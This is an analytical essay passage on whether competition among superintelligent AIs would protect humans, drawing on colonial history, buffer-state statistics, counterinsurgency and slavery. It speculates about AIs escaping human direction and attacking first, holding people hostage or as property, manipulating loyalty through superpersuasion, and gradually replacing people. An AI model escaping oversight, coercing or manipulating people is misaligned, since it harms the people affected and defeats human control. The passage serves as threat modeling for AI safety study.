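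Faster research doesn't necessarily help one company pull away, since its competitors have AI too. The lead keeps passing from one company to another. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, while its successor, K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind. This is good evidence that leads haven't been growing so far, because if being ahead already helped a company get further ahead, the same company should stay in front and followers should fall further behind. It is weaker evidence about what would happen once AIs could do the research without people, because a follower that reached that point 64 days late might never catch up.

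### Are several companies several AIs?

A close race between companies doesn't guarantee that there will be several rival AIs. Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 are separate products that use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Even AIs from different companies would count as a single AI if they ended up with the same goals.

People might also continue to direct the AIs. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, concludes that people could probably survive if a few governments each controlled a superintelligence. The rivals would then be the governments. An AI that reliably followed orders would keep or abandon a human group because its government told it to, whether or not the group was useful to the AI.

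Some AIs might escape human direction before others. If only one did, its rivals would still obey people, and people would be in a much stronger position than if they had to offer their help to indifferent AIs. But this advantage might not last long. The escaped AI would have good reason to attack before the others had a defense, and the people in charge of those AIs might still be arguing about whether it had escaped.

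## How have weaker peoples fared between stronger rivals?

Some weaker peoples did well for decades while several stronger powers competed for their help. How they fared afterwards depended mostly on whether the winner still needed them.

### The Haudenosaunee between France and Britain

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations, later six, in what is now upstate New York. Their land lay between the English in Albany and the French in Montreal. They had experienced warriors and furs to trade, and an army could hardly march from one colony to the other without their consent.

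In the 1690s the Haudenosaunee confederacy fought on the English side and did badly. French expeditions destroyed Mohawk and Oneida towns, and the English gave little help. By an English count, the confederacy's fighting men fell from 2,550 in 1689 to 1,230 in 1698. England and France made peace in 1697 but left the Haudenosaunee to end their own war with the French.

In 1701 delegates of the Haudenosaunee confederacy made peace with the French at Montreal and promised to stay neutral in future wars between France and England. That same summer, other delegates in Albany gave the English king a deed to a huge western hunting ground, much of which the Haudenosaunee no longer controlled. For about half a century the French and English colonies both sent them guns, powder and cloth. Their neutrality was in effect conditional, since each colony knew that attacking the confederacy would drive it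 to the other side.

The policy depended on there being two colonies. In 1759, as Britain was winning its last war against France in North America, about 900 Haudenosaunee warriors helped it capture Fort Niagara. France formally gave up Canada in 1763. By then the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had cut back the presents and restricted the supply of gunpowder because he no longer saw a need to buy anyone's friendship.

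Several Native nations went to war over this in 1763, joined by some of the Seneca, the westernmost Haudenosaunee nation. They took eight British forts. Britain then brought back the presents and forbade its colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, though many went anyway. The Haudenosaunee and their neighbors kept some influence after the rivalry ended because fighting them was still a heavy burden for Britain.

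The American Revolution created a new rivalry that split the Haudenosaunee confederacy. Most of the Mohawks and Senecas sided with Britain, while most of the Oneidas sided with the Americans. An American army destroyed about forty Haudenosaunee towns in 1779. In the peace of 1783, Britain ceded its allies' land to the United States without consulting them.

The Oneidas had sided with the winner, but this didn't help them much. A 1788 treaty with New York left them 300,000 acres of a homeland of roughly 6 million. Britain treated its defeated allies somewhat better by giving them land on the Grand River in Canada. It wanted warriors nearby in case it had to fight the United States again.

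### Tlaxcala and Cortés

Tlaxcala was an independent state in central Mexico. The Aztec Empire had surrounded it and cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 with several hundred Spaniards, the Tlaxcalans fought him at first and then offered him an alliance.

The Tlaxcalans supplied the Spaniards with thousands of warriors, along with food and porters. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed them but renewed the alliance instead. In 1521 the Spaniards and their Native allies captured Tenochtitlan, which the Spaniards could not have done alone.

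Tlaxcala did better than most of its neighbors under Spanish rule. The Crown did not put it under an encomienda, which gave an individual Spaniard the right to a town's labor and tribute. Tlaxcala also kept its own council. In 1591, seventy years after the conquest, 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle Spain's northern frontier in return for noble status, freedom from tribute, and the right to ride horses and carry arms.

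Gratitude may have been part of the reason, but Spain also still needed Tlaxcala. Few Spaniards lived in Mexico in the sixteenth century, and they relied on Native soldiers and settlers for each new conquest. The Tlaxcalans sent delegations to Spain to remind the Crown of their service and argued their case under Spanish law.

Other allies got less. Huejotzingo, a neighboring town that had also helped Cortés, wrote to King Philip II in 1560 to complain that its tribute was ruinous. Alliances also gave no protection from the new diseases, which killed most of the people of central Mexico, including Tlaxcalans, within about a century.

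By helping Cortés defeat the Aztecs, Tlaxcala also removed the only power that could have balanced the Spaniards. While the Aztecs lasted, Cortés had to worry about losing his allies. After 1521 the Tlaxcalans could petition the Crown but had nobody else to turn to. A human group that helped one AI defeat its last rival would be in the same position. It would have to hope that the AI still needed it for something, as the Spaniards needed Tlaxcalans to settle their frontiers.

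### Dividing Africa

African rulers on the coast had long played European traders off against one another. This became much harder in the 1880s, when the European powers began to claim the continent. Fourteen governments, none of them African, sent delegates to the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which set rules for claiming land on the African coast.

Most of the borders came from later deals between pairs of European governments. In 1890, for instance, Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar and gave up other claims in East Africa in return for Heligoland, a small British island in the North Sea. That year the powers also agreed in Brussels to restrict the sale of modern guns across most of tropical Africa, which made it harder for any African state to arm itself by dealing with several powers.

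Samori Ture, who ruled a large state in West Africa, tried to use Britain against France. He bought rifles through the British colony of Sierra Leone and offered to accept British protection. But Britain cared more about its relations with France, and in 1889 the two governments agreed on a boundary that left most of his territory on the French side. The French captured him in 1898.

Trade agreements didn't give much protection either. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal writes that African and Asian countries that had only commercial deals with Britain or France were more likely to lose their independence than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab, and many Indian leaders thought the treaties meant Britain recognized them as states.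 But Britain never opened diplomatic missions there, and the absence of missions was often a sign that it would invade.

European governments had an elaborate body of law for dealing with one another, and they mostly left African states outside it. This counts against Hanson's hope that the law AIs use among themselves would also protect people.

The partition also supports Yudkowsky's objection that rivals will make deals at the expense of the weak. The European powers deeply distrusted one another, couldn't read one another's minds, and were fighting a world war within thirty years of the Berlin Conference. Yet they divided nearly all of Africa with very little fighting among themselves, because each preferred a share of the continent to a war over the rest.

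Ethiopia was the main exception. Emperor Menelik II bought modern weapons from several European countries, including Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. His success shows what a weaker state could gain when the powers failed to act together. That advantage didn't last. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed on how to protect their interests if Ethiopia broke up. When Italy invaded in 1935, Britain and France did little to stop it, partly because they wanted Italian support against Germany. Italy then sided with Germany in the Second World War, and in 1941 British troops helped the Ethiopians drive the Italians out.

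The same European rivalry hurt Ethiopia in 1935, when Britain was trying to win Italy's support, and helped it in 1941, after Britain had lost that support.

### Horses in peace and war

Unlike weaker peoples, horses couldn't bargain with anyone, but rival armies needed them for thousands of years. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, uses the history of horses to argue that neither trade with superintelligences nor competition among them is likely to save people.

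People domesticated horses by about 3500 BC, and perhaps much earlier. For the first three or four thousand years, people used them mostly for war. Between about 1000 AD and the Industrial Revolution, horses also became the main draft animals on European farms.

Some people expected canals, railroads and even bicycles to make horses useless. Railroads did replace horses over long distances, but they carried so many more people and goods that horses gained more work on short trips to and from stations than they lost on long ones. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, notes that horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war in 1910, after decades of rapid technological progress. Growing demand for human work alongside AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI will keep needing people.

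The change came when machines could do almost everything a horse could. By Lowenstein's figures, the United States had over 25 million horses, ponies and donkeys in 1920 and about 3 million in 1970, a fall of 88 percent, or about 4 percent a year. Since a horse can live for about 25 years, owners could have managed much of this by breeding fewer foals, but they also sent many horses to slaughter. As Lowenstein points out, people weren't fond enough of horses to keep using huge amounts of land to grow feed for animals they no longer needed.

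Armies looked after their horses while they needed them, and governments ran stud farms and employed army vets. Even so, by a common estimate, about eight million horses, donkeys and mules died in the First World War. After it ended, the British army sold many of its surviving horses abroad, some of them to butchers.

The great powers remained rivals long after their armies had given up horses. Germany still used more than two million horses in the Second World War because it was short of trucks. Rivalry even sped up the change, since every army wanted tanks and trucks before its enemies had them. This supports Lowenstein's conclusion in the case where machines can replace people, because an AI under pressure from rivals would have the same reason to replace them quickly.

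Cavalry horses are a weaker guide to the fate of people who can still bargain. A captured horse served its new owner as well as its old one, so nobody had to treat horses well to keep them loyal. People are harder to control because they can refuse to work, change sides or negotiate with both rivals. But these abilities get people better terms only if someone wants their help.

### Do states between rivals die more often?

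The cases above could be unusual, so a larger sample helps. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal defines "state death" as a state formally losing control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, even after allowing for their power and alliances. This is the opposite of what we would expect if rivalry among the strong protected the weak.

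*Knowt's State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on the article, reports that 50 of the 202 states in the sample died, 35 of them violently. At any given time, buffer states were about 2.4 times as likely as other states to die violently, and about 3.1 times as likely to die in any way. A state's own power and its alliances made almost no difference to its risk of violent death. After 1945, that risk fell to about 6% of its earlier level.

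To see what these ratios mean, suppose that a state that wasn't a buffer had a 0.2 percent chance of dying violently each year before 1945. That number is invented, but it roughly fits a quarter of states dying over 130 years.

| State | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Not a buffer, at the rate before 1945 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Buffer, at the rate before 1945 | 0.48% | 38% |
| Not a buffer, at the rate after 1945 | 0.012% | 1% |
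| Buffer, at the rate after 1945 | 0.029% | 3% |

Fazal's explanation is that each rival would rather leave the buffer alone than fight over it, but fears that the other will seize it first, and neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose leaving the buffer alone is worth 5 to a rival if the other does the same and −10 if the other seizes it, while seizing it first is worth 3. If the rival thinks the other will seize it with probability q, it expects 5 − 15q from waiting. It therefore does better to seize the buffer when q is above 2/15, or about 13 percent, so a fairly small suspicion is enough to destroy a state that both rivals would have preferred to leave alone.

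This is the danger in the earlier example of an AI that destroys a human group only to keep it from a rival. It also suggests that AIs that could trust each other's promises would have less reason to seize people's territory. But rivals that trust each other can also agree to divide a buffer between them. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland this way between 1772 and 1795, each taking a share so that it wouldn't fall behind the others.

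Researchers disagree about whether buffer states die because they lie between rivals. In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted state death. Rivals often have such disputes, so buffer states might die because of the disputes rather than their location. A book chapter, *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), tested both explanations and found strong support for the effect of being a buffer but none for territorial disputes. It also found that buffer states were more likely to lose wars, which accounts for part of their higher risk of death.

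The chapter also covers "territorial contenders", groups that govern territory without full recognition as states. Fazal's list, by contrast, includes only states with at least half a million people and some form of international recognition, which would exclude the Haudenosaunee and most of the African states that Europe divided. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reviewed a book by the political scientist Douglas Lemke that uses data on such contenders since 1810. According to the review, many findings about the deaths of states also hold for contenders.

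Some buffer states have survived. In her book *State Death*, Fazal describes these as rare cases in which something limited the neighbors' resources or their incentives to attack. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Britain and France agreed in 1896 to keep their armies out of central Siam, and the country stayed independent. But over the next thirteen years, it gave up territory on its edges to both.

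The statistics have two limits as a test of the argument about rival AIs. They compare states between two rivals with other states that also had several neighbors, so they don't show how buffer states would have done under a single world power. They also count the deaths of states, and a state can die while its people survive. Poles went on living in Poland after 1795, and the country regained its independence in 1918. Fazal says that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of this. Such a revival requires surviving people, so it would be impossible if an AI had replaced them all with solar panels.

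### Why did conquest become rare?

States almost stopped dying violently during the Cold War, even though it was one of the most intense rivalries in history. Fazal's main explanation is a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted after 1945 because it thought stable borders served its interests. She also mentions nuclear weapons, which made great powers more afraid of war, and trade, which let countries get one another's resources without invading.

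The norm against conquest is the best historical evidence that weak parties can be safe among strong rivals. Some governments followed it because they wanted no more land, and others because they feared punishment, so it didn't require the strong to care about the weak. Rival AIs might likewise agree to leave human territory alone if fighting over it had become too dangerous.

However, the norm protected states as members of a system that included the great powers, and newly independent countries helped write it into the founding documents of their regional organizations. People would need a similar place in whatever rules the AIs made. Fazal also warns that norms can fade if nobody punishes those who break them, and she wrote her article because Russia had just invaded Ukraine.

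Safe borders didn't always help the people inside them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, didn't need a strong army to defend his country, so he could concentrate on enriching himself. A government that has to defend itself may need its people more and may have to treat them better.

### Soldiers, votes and welfare

Competition might also help weaker people because a ruler with strong enemies may need many soldiers, who can ask for something in return.

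Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied why states wanted so many soldiers, using data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railroads, an army had to live largely off the land it crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. Railroads could carry food and ammunition to the front, and some countries could then put 10 percent or more of their population in uniform.

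Armies became significantly larger after 1859, when railroads first played a major part in a war, and smaller after 1970, around the time cruise missiles appeared. Onorato and colleagues found no similar increase after the French Revolution of 1789, although many scholars credit it with creating the mass army. Countries with more railroad track also mobilized a larger share of their people, and countries with cruise missiles a smaller share.

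The finding about railroads is stronger than the one about cruise missiles. Governments that expected a war often took control of their railroads, but with a few exceptions they didn't build more track, so plans for large armies probably don't explain the correlation. Onorato and colleagues don't have similar evidence for cruise missiles, which a country might buy because it has already decided to have a smaller army.

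They also cite research linking the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the share of income going to the rich. Many scholars think these wars also helped create the welfare state. Votes sometimes followed military service too. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men and many women in 1918, raising the number of voters from about 8 million to 21 million. In 1916 France confirmed the citizenship of Africans in four Senegalese towns, after their representative in the French parliament had offered their military service in exchange.

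Rulers could also break their promises. King Frederick William III of Prussia promised his people a constitution in May 1815, as Prussia prepared to fight Napoleon, who had returned to power. Napoleon lost at Waterloo the next month, and the king never kept the promise. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, and in 1917 Britain promised India gradual progress toward self-government. In 1919 it introduced limited reforms and a law that let it imprison people without trial.

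People who won rights while the army needed them mostly kept those rights afterward. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and kept it there after ending conscription two years later. This is good reason to think that rights won during a rivalry can outlast it. But those young people were still useful as workers and taxpayers, and they could now vote against anyone who tried to take the vote away. An AI that no longer needed people for anything would have neither of these reasons to preserve their rights.

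### How different were the two sides?

In all of these cases except the horses, the weaker people were as intelligent as the people they dealt with. They could learn to use a rifle or argue in a foreign court within a few years. The Haudenosaunee even got European governors to follow Haudenosaunee diplomatic customs, such as exchanging belts of wampum beads to confirm what each side had said.

Even a small gap in understanding could be dangerous. In 1889 Ethiopia signed a treaty with Italy in two languages. The Amharic version allowed Ethiopia to use Italy's help in dealing with other European governments, while the Italian version required it to, which would have made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate. Emperor Menelik discovered the difference and rejected the treaty. A superintelligence could presumably write an agreement with a catch that no human reader would find.

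History might also make the outlook seem worse than it is, because conquests get more attention than small countries that nobody bothered to conquer. Andorra, in the mountains between France and Spain, has survived since 1278 under two joint rulers, originally a Spanish bishop and a French count. Neither neighbor had much to gain by taking it. A human group might survive between two AIs for the same reason, but only if the AIs had little use for its land.

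The number of rivals probably mattered less than what the stronger side wanted from the weaker one. Colonial governments in much of Africa wanted workers, and often used taxes to force people into mines and plantations. They treated these workers brutally, but had a reason to keep them alive. Settlers in North America and Australia mostly wanted land, and drove out or killed many of the people who lived on it. An AI with its own machines would need few workers, so its interests would be closer to the settlers'.

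## Does being a strategic asset protect people or endanger them?

People who help one AI also hinder its rivals. That AI has a reason to keep them alive, but the rivals may have a reason to kill them or hold them hostage. Even the AI they help might treat them as property, or abandon them once a machine could do their work.

### Denying people to a rival

Governments fighting guerrillas face much the same choice as an AI whose rival has human helpers. Guerrillas are hard to defeat in battle, and they depend on local civilians for food, shelter and information, so a government may attack the civilians instead. Scholars call this "draining the sea", after Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they swim in.

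*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004), a study of 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely where civilians actively supported the guerrillas or where the guerrillas seriously threatened the government. The danger to civilians was therefore greatest where the guerrillas relied most on their help.

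In *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, a review of the statistical research, Hoeffler (2016) notes that the study counts only killings with more than 50,000 deaths, and adds that causation could run the other way, since civilians may support guerrillas because they already fear the government.

Other researchers disagree about which wars are worst for civilians. Using more detailed data, Krcmaric (2018) found in *Varieties of civil war and mass killing* that mass killings were more likely to begin in conventional civil wars than in guerrilla wars. Krcmaric argues that a government can often do better against guerrillas by protecting civilians and winning them over. But Balcells and Kalyvas found in *Does Warfare Matter* that irregular wars, which include guerrilla wars, do more harm to civilians.

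The data are also poor. Kalyvas (2004) warns in *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars* that most civil wars are fought in the countryside, while the people who write about them mostly stay in cities. In Greece, he found several massacres that no published history had recorded.

These studies disagree about how often governments attack or remove civilians to cut off guerrillas' support, but some certainly have. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, British troops burned about 30,000 farms in southern Africa and moved civilians into camps. About 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died in the camps. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes treats this war as a case where indiscriminate violence defeated an insurgency. Civilians can also become targets in wars without guerrillas. In 1942 the British Air Ministry told its bomber force to concentrate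 on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, because Germany's war effort depended on them.

Hoeffler's review reports that armed groups are less likely to commit atrocities against civilians when they rely on local people for resources. Rebels funded by foreign governments abuse civilians more, and those with several foreign backers abuse them even more, because no single backer can restrain them. So being useful to an armed group can protect civilians from that group but expose them to its enemies.

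An AI might also try to recruit its rival's helpers instead of killing them. If a human group adds 2 units of strength to AI B, killing the group shifts the balance toward AI A by 2, while recruiting it shifts the balance by 4. If A has time for only one attempt, it does better to try recruiting the group whenever the chance of recruiting it is above one half.

People who would join whichever AI treated them better might therefore survive. But if A could predict that they would never leave B, their loyalty would put them in danger, because A could deprive B of their help only by killing or capturing them.

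A rival can sometimes deprive its enemy of people by freeing them. In 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, offered freedom to people enslaved by American rebels if they would fight for Britain. He didn't offer it to people enslaved by loyalists, since freeing them would have hurt Britain's own side.

### People as hostages

If one AI values people, a rival can threaten them. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* that some of the largest risks of extreme suffering come from agents that would cause it deliberately. An AI indifferent to people would gain nothing from their suffering itself, but might cause it to make a rival give way. This could be worse for people than being killed for their land, because the AI would need to keep its hostages alive to go on threatening them.

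How much an AI would give up to save human hostages depends on whether it could replace them. Suppose a human group's work is worth 20 to AI B, but B could build machines to do the same work for 5. If AI A threatens to kill the group unless B hands over 15, B is better off refusing and building the machines. An AI that cared about people for their own sake couldn't replace them and might hand over the 15. Aligned AIs that would defend people's interests among the other AIs would therefore also give those AIs a reason to threaten people.

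In 1152, while besieging a castle at Newbury, King Stephen of England threatened to hang a boy called William Marshal because William's father had broken a truce. According to William's biography, the father replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make better sons. An AI indifferent to people could sincerely give the same answer if a rival threatened the people it kept. Stephen took pity on the boy and let him live, but an equally indifferent rival AI wouldn't feel pity.

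Many threats are bluffs, because the one making the threat usually gains nothing by carrying it out after the other side has refused. But the transparency that could help AIs keep agreements could also help them make credible threats. If B can read A's code and see that A will carry out its threat, B has to take it seriously. But if A can see that B will never pay, A has no reason to threaten people. The danger is greatest if A commits to carrying out its threat and B commits to refusing before either learns what the other has done, because A might then harm people even though neither AI gains by it.

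One proposed safeguard is a surrogate goal, which gives threats a harmless target. A designer might make an AI respond to threats against a worthless statue exactly as it would to threats against people. A rival could then gain just as much by threatening the statue, and nobody would get hurt if it carried out the threat. For this to work, the rival would have to believe that the AI would make concessions to protect the statue, and would have to find the statue at least as easy to threaten as people. A surrogate goal would be most useful for an AI designed to care about people, since an indifferent AI would concede little to protect them anyway.

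### Caught in the fighting

AIs could also kill people unintentionally in a war with each other. According to the forum post *AI Neorealism*, such a war could start if new weapons favored the attacker and AIs couldn't make binding promises, because each might attack for fear that the other would attack first. Partial success in alignment could add to this risk, because an AI that lets people correct it can't guarantee what it will do after they change it.

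An indifferent AI would care about deaths from an attack only if they affected its own position. Losing its own helpers would hurt that position, killing its rival's helpers would improve it, and the deaths of people who helped neither would hardly matter. Rivalry therefore gives an AI a reason to avoid killing people near its own power plants, but not elsewhere.

The most useful people might also live in the most dangerous places, since workers at power plants, chip factories and data centers would be close to the most likely targets. A remote farming village would be less exposed to the fighting, but distance wouldn't protect it from engineered diseases or from smoke that darkened the sky and ruined its crops.

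AI might also make wars less likely. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* points out that an arms race depends on some uncertainty about who will win, because a rival that is sure to lose has little reason to keep racing. AIs that could measure one another's strength accurately might therefore race less. People would then be safer from war, but AIs that could foresee who would win would also have less use for human allies.

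### People as property

In Thompson's model, an AI taxes people when that yields more than plundering them. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people's output and paid them nothing would be a "rational slave-owner". A patient owner would avoid torture if it reduced what people produced, and would provide food, healthcare and education when these made people more productive in the long run.

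This gives an AI a reason to look after people it needs, and research on human conflicts offers some support. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) predict that mass killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money and labor is not very productive. Their data confirm the role of resources such as oil and diamonds. But once machines had overtaken human workers, people would be in this position, producing little on valuable land.

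Owners also have less reason to keep workers healthy if replacements are easy to get. Suppose a worker produces 10 units a year. Good food and rest take 4 units a year and keep the worker going for 20 years, while the bare minimum takes 1 unit a year and wears the worker out in 5 years. If replacing a worker takes R units, the owner's yearly gain is 6 − R/20 with good treatment and 9 − R/5 with bad treatment. The owner gains more from good treatment only if R is above 20.

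Sugar planters in the Caribbean often found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep the people they already enslaved alive. Britain's Caribbean colonies took in more than 2 million enslaved Africans, but fewer than 700,000 enslaved people lived there when slavery ended in the 1830s. Mainland North America took in about 400,000, and the United States had almost 4 million enslaved people by 1860. Tropical disease and the exhausting work of growing sugar explain much of the difference, but easy replacement also gave Caribbean planters less reason to prevent deaths.

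Thompson argues only that self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty", but much of the cruelty of slavery was useful to owners. Whipping could force people to work faster, and selling one member of a family could frighten the rest. Owners also gave up possible gains in output to keep control. Several southern states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read, partly because white people feared that those who could read would organize revolts.

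Competition between owners helps captives only if the captives have some chance of escaping. If treating workers well enough that they stayed took 2 units of resources a year and fencing them in took 0.5, an AI indifferent to their welfare would fence them in.

### Manufactured loyalty

An AI that wants people's loyalty might manipulate them instead of treating them well. *AI Neorealism* describes "superpersuasion", in which an AI produces words or images that reliably make people adopt its goals. An AI might learn this from persuasive human writing or from training that rewards it for winning people's approval. The post also imagines many AIs together creating a new human culture with an alien ideology.

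Superpersuasion, like forged evidence, would weaken the protection people get from a conditional policy, because an AI that could convince people it was treating them fairly wouldn't have to treat them fairly.

A rival could help by telling people the truth about how their AI was treating them. But the rival would also want to win them over, and might tell them whatever was most persuasive. People might do better by comparing the two accounts than by trusting either, as jurors do with opposing lawyers. This would be harder than a juror's task, though, because people might not be able to follow the AIs' arguments.

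An AI could also cut its people off from outside information so that they can't compare it with its rivals. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union spent heavily on jamming Western radio broadcasts. It would have had less reason to do so without a rival trying to reach its citizens. Competition for loyalty can therefore make people less free even when neither side uses force.

### Dropping people first

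Rivalry also rewards an AI for replacing people once machines can do the same work with fewer resources. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies this way without any AI attacking them. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over each role, people lose some of their influence.

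A company that kept slower and more expensive human workers could lose customers to one that didn't. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' taxes, as some oil-rich states do today. These changes could reinforce one another, since AI companies might use their profits to lobby for laws that made replacing people easier.

AI Impacts gives a smaller example. Shoppers don't compare every price, so a company can afford to treat its employees a little better than it has to. If AI tools always found the lowest price, that better treatment could put the company out of business, and many workers might be worse off so that each shopper could save a few cents.

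Competition can make things worse without killing everyone, though, and AI Impacts doesn't know of a case where it has had a result that bad. Another reply is that if people's AIs were truly aligned with them, those AIs would warn them and help them agree on laws to stop the process. Disempowerment would then be a sign that the AIs weren't aligned. This is a good reply if people can still make and enforce such laws, but one person's loyal AI couldn't stop a race between all the others. The reply also doesn't apply to indifferent superintelligences, which wouldn't be trying to help people.

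An AI that keeps people falls further behind its rivals if its spending on them grows in step with its resources. Suppose AIs A and B each start with 100 units of resources and grow by 10 percent a year, but A spends 1 unit a year on people who contribute nothing. A falls behind, but never by more than 10 percent, because 1 unit becomes a smaller share of its resources each year. If A instead spent 1 percent of its resources on people every year, it would grow by 9 percent a year and have half as much as B after about 76 years.

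An AI could therefore keep a fixed number of people without falling further and further behind. But in a close contest, a 10 percent lead might be enough for B to win. People could be in the most danger just after machines become able to replace them, if the AIs are still closely matched.

### Could competition produce kinder AIs?

Competition might instead lead AIs to develop values that people would recognize. The writer Scott Alexander feared in *Meditations on Moloch* that fierce competition would eventually strip away every value that didn't help an agent compete. Beren Millidge replies that human values came from such competition. Groups whose members cooperated did better than individuals who fought alone, so evolution favored affection, friendship, and anger at cheaters.

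Competition also doesn't have to make competitors alike. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but many species still coexist. When one species becomes very common, others do well by specializing against it. Millidge compares this to people banding together against someone trying to take over.

Millidge lists six conditions for cooperative values to develop. The table's middle column gives Millidge's view of how they might apply among AIs, and the last column applies them to dealings between AIs and people.

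| Condition | Among AIs | Between AIs and people |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Could fail if one AI pulls ahead | Fails from the start |
| Gains from dealing with each other | Smaller if each AI has a single narrow goal | Last only while people are useful |
| Ways to prevent cheating | Perhaps excellent, if AIs can read each other's minds | AIs can watch people, but people can't check AIs |
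| Memory and reputation | Better than among people | An AI would remember, but might not care what people thought of it |
| Good communication | Much faster than speech | Limited to human speed |
| Limits on calculation | Could be weak | An AI might work out when betraying people was safe |

The last condition matters because having values makes it unnecessary to calculate the consequences of every choice. Someone who refuses to steal doesn't have to work out whether a particular theft would go unpunished. An AI that could calculate the consequences every time might behave honestly whenever it was useful, without valuing honesty itself.

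Millidge makes a good case that several AIs might learn to cooperate with one another, but the case that they would be kind to people is much weaker. People developed friendship, fairness and a hatred of cheating while hunting many other species to extinction. AIs could likewise have a rich moral life among themselves that didn't include people.

Millidge admits to having no good answers for how people should respond, but suggests making as many AIs as possible at least partly aligned, so that they could band together against one that wanted only paperclips. Another suggestion is to connect human brains directly to computers so that people could take part in AI society. This would help people communicate with AIs, but even a person who could talk at the AIs' speed might have nothing the AIs wanted.

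The competition between AIs might not last either. Empires are limited in size partly because a ruler has to rely on generals and officials, who may rebel or keep the taxes they collect. An AI could send out copies of itself instead, and separate AIs might join into a "super-mind". Millidge expects the chance of ending up with a single AI to grow over time.

### Which people would be safe?

An AI with a good reason to keep one human group wouldn't necessarily have a reason to keep any other. It might want a community that had honored its agreements for generations but have no use for a city whose government changed its policies every four years. And if one crew could run a power plant, a second would be useful only as a reserve.

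After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British recruited more soldiers from groups such as the Sikhs and Gurkhas, many of whom had fought on the British side, and fewer from the regions where soldiers had mutinied. The favored groups gained jobs and status by being dependable. But this gave the British no reason to treat other Indians better, and the favored soldiers could help keep the rest under control.

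The groups most at risk might be those living on valuable land. According to Hoeffler's review, Esteban and colleagues found that ethnic groups were more likely to be victims of mass killing if their region had good soil, oil or diamonds. An AI with one reliable human ally might protect that ally while clearing a neighboring group off a mineral deposit.

A useful group could try to protect other people by refusing to help the AI unless it keeps them safe. Suppose a power plant's crew contributes 10 units a year, and keeping a thousand other people safe takes 0.5 units. If the crew demands protection for 15,000 people, the AI accepts, because it gains 10 units and gives up 7.5. If the crew demands protection for 25,000, the AI refuses, because that would take 12.5. Such a deal could protect children, the old and the sick even though an indifferent AI had no use for them.

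A crew that runs a plant for the AI can successfully bargain for other people's safety only if the AI can't find a less demanding crew. If ten crews could run the plant and the AI needed just one, a crew might offer to work in return for the safety of only 5,000 people, and another might ask only for its own families' safety. Trade unions have the same problem with strikebreakers. All ten crews would do better by holding out together, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal before the others did.

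If rival AIs needed more crews than there were, they would have to compete for them, and each crew could insist on safety for many others. But with about eight billion people and perhaps only a few superintelligences, it seems much more likely that there would be more crews than the AIs needed, and that crews would have to compete with one another, except for groups with rare skills or control of something an AI couldn't easily seize.
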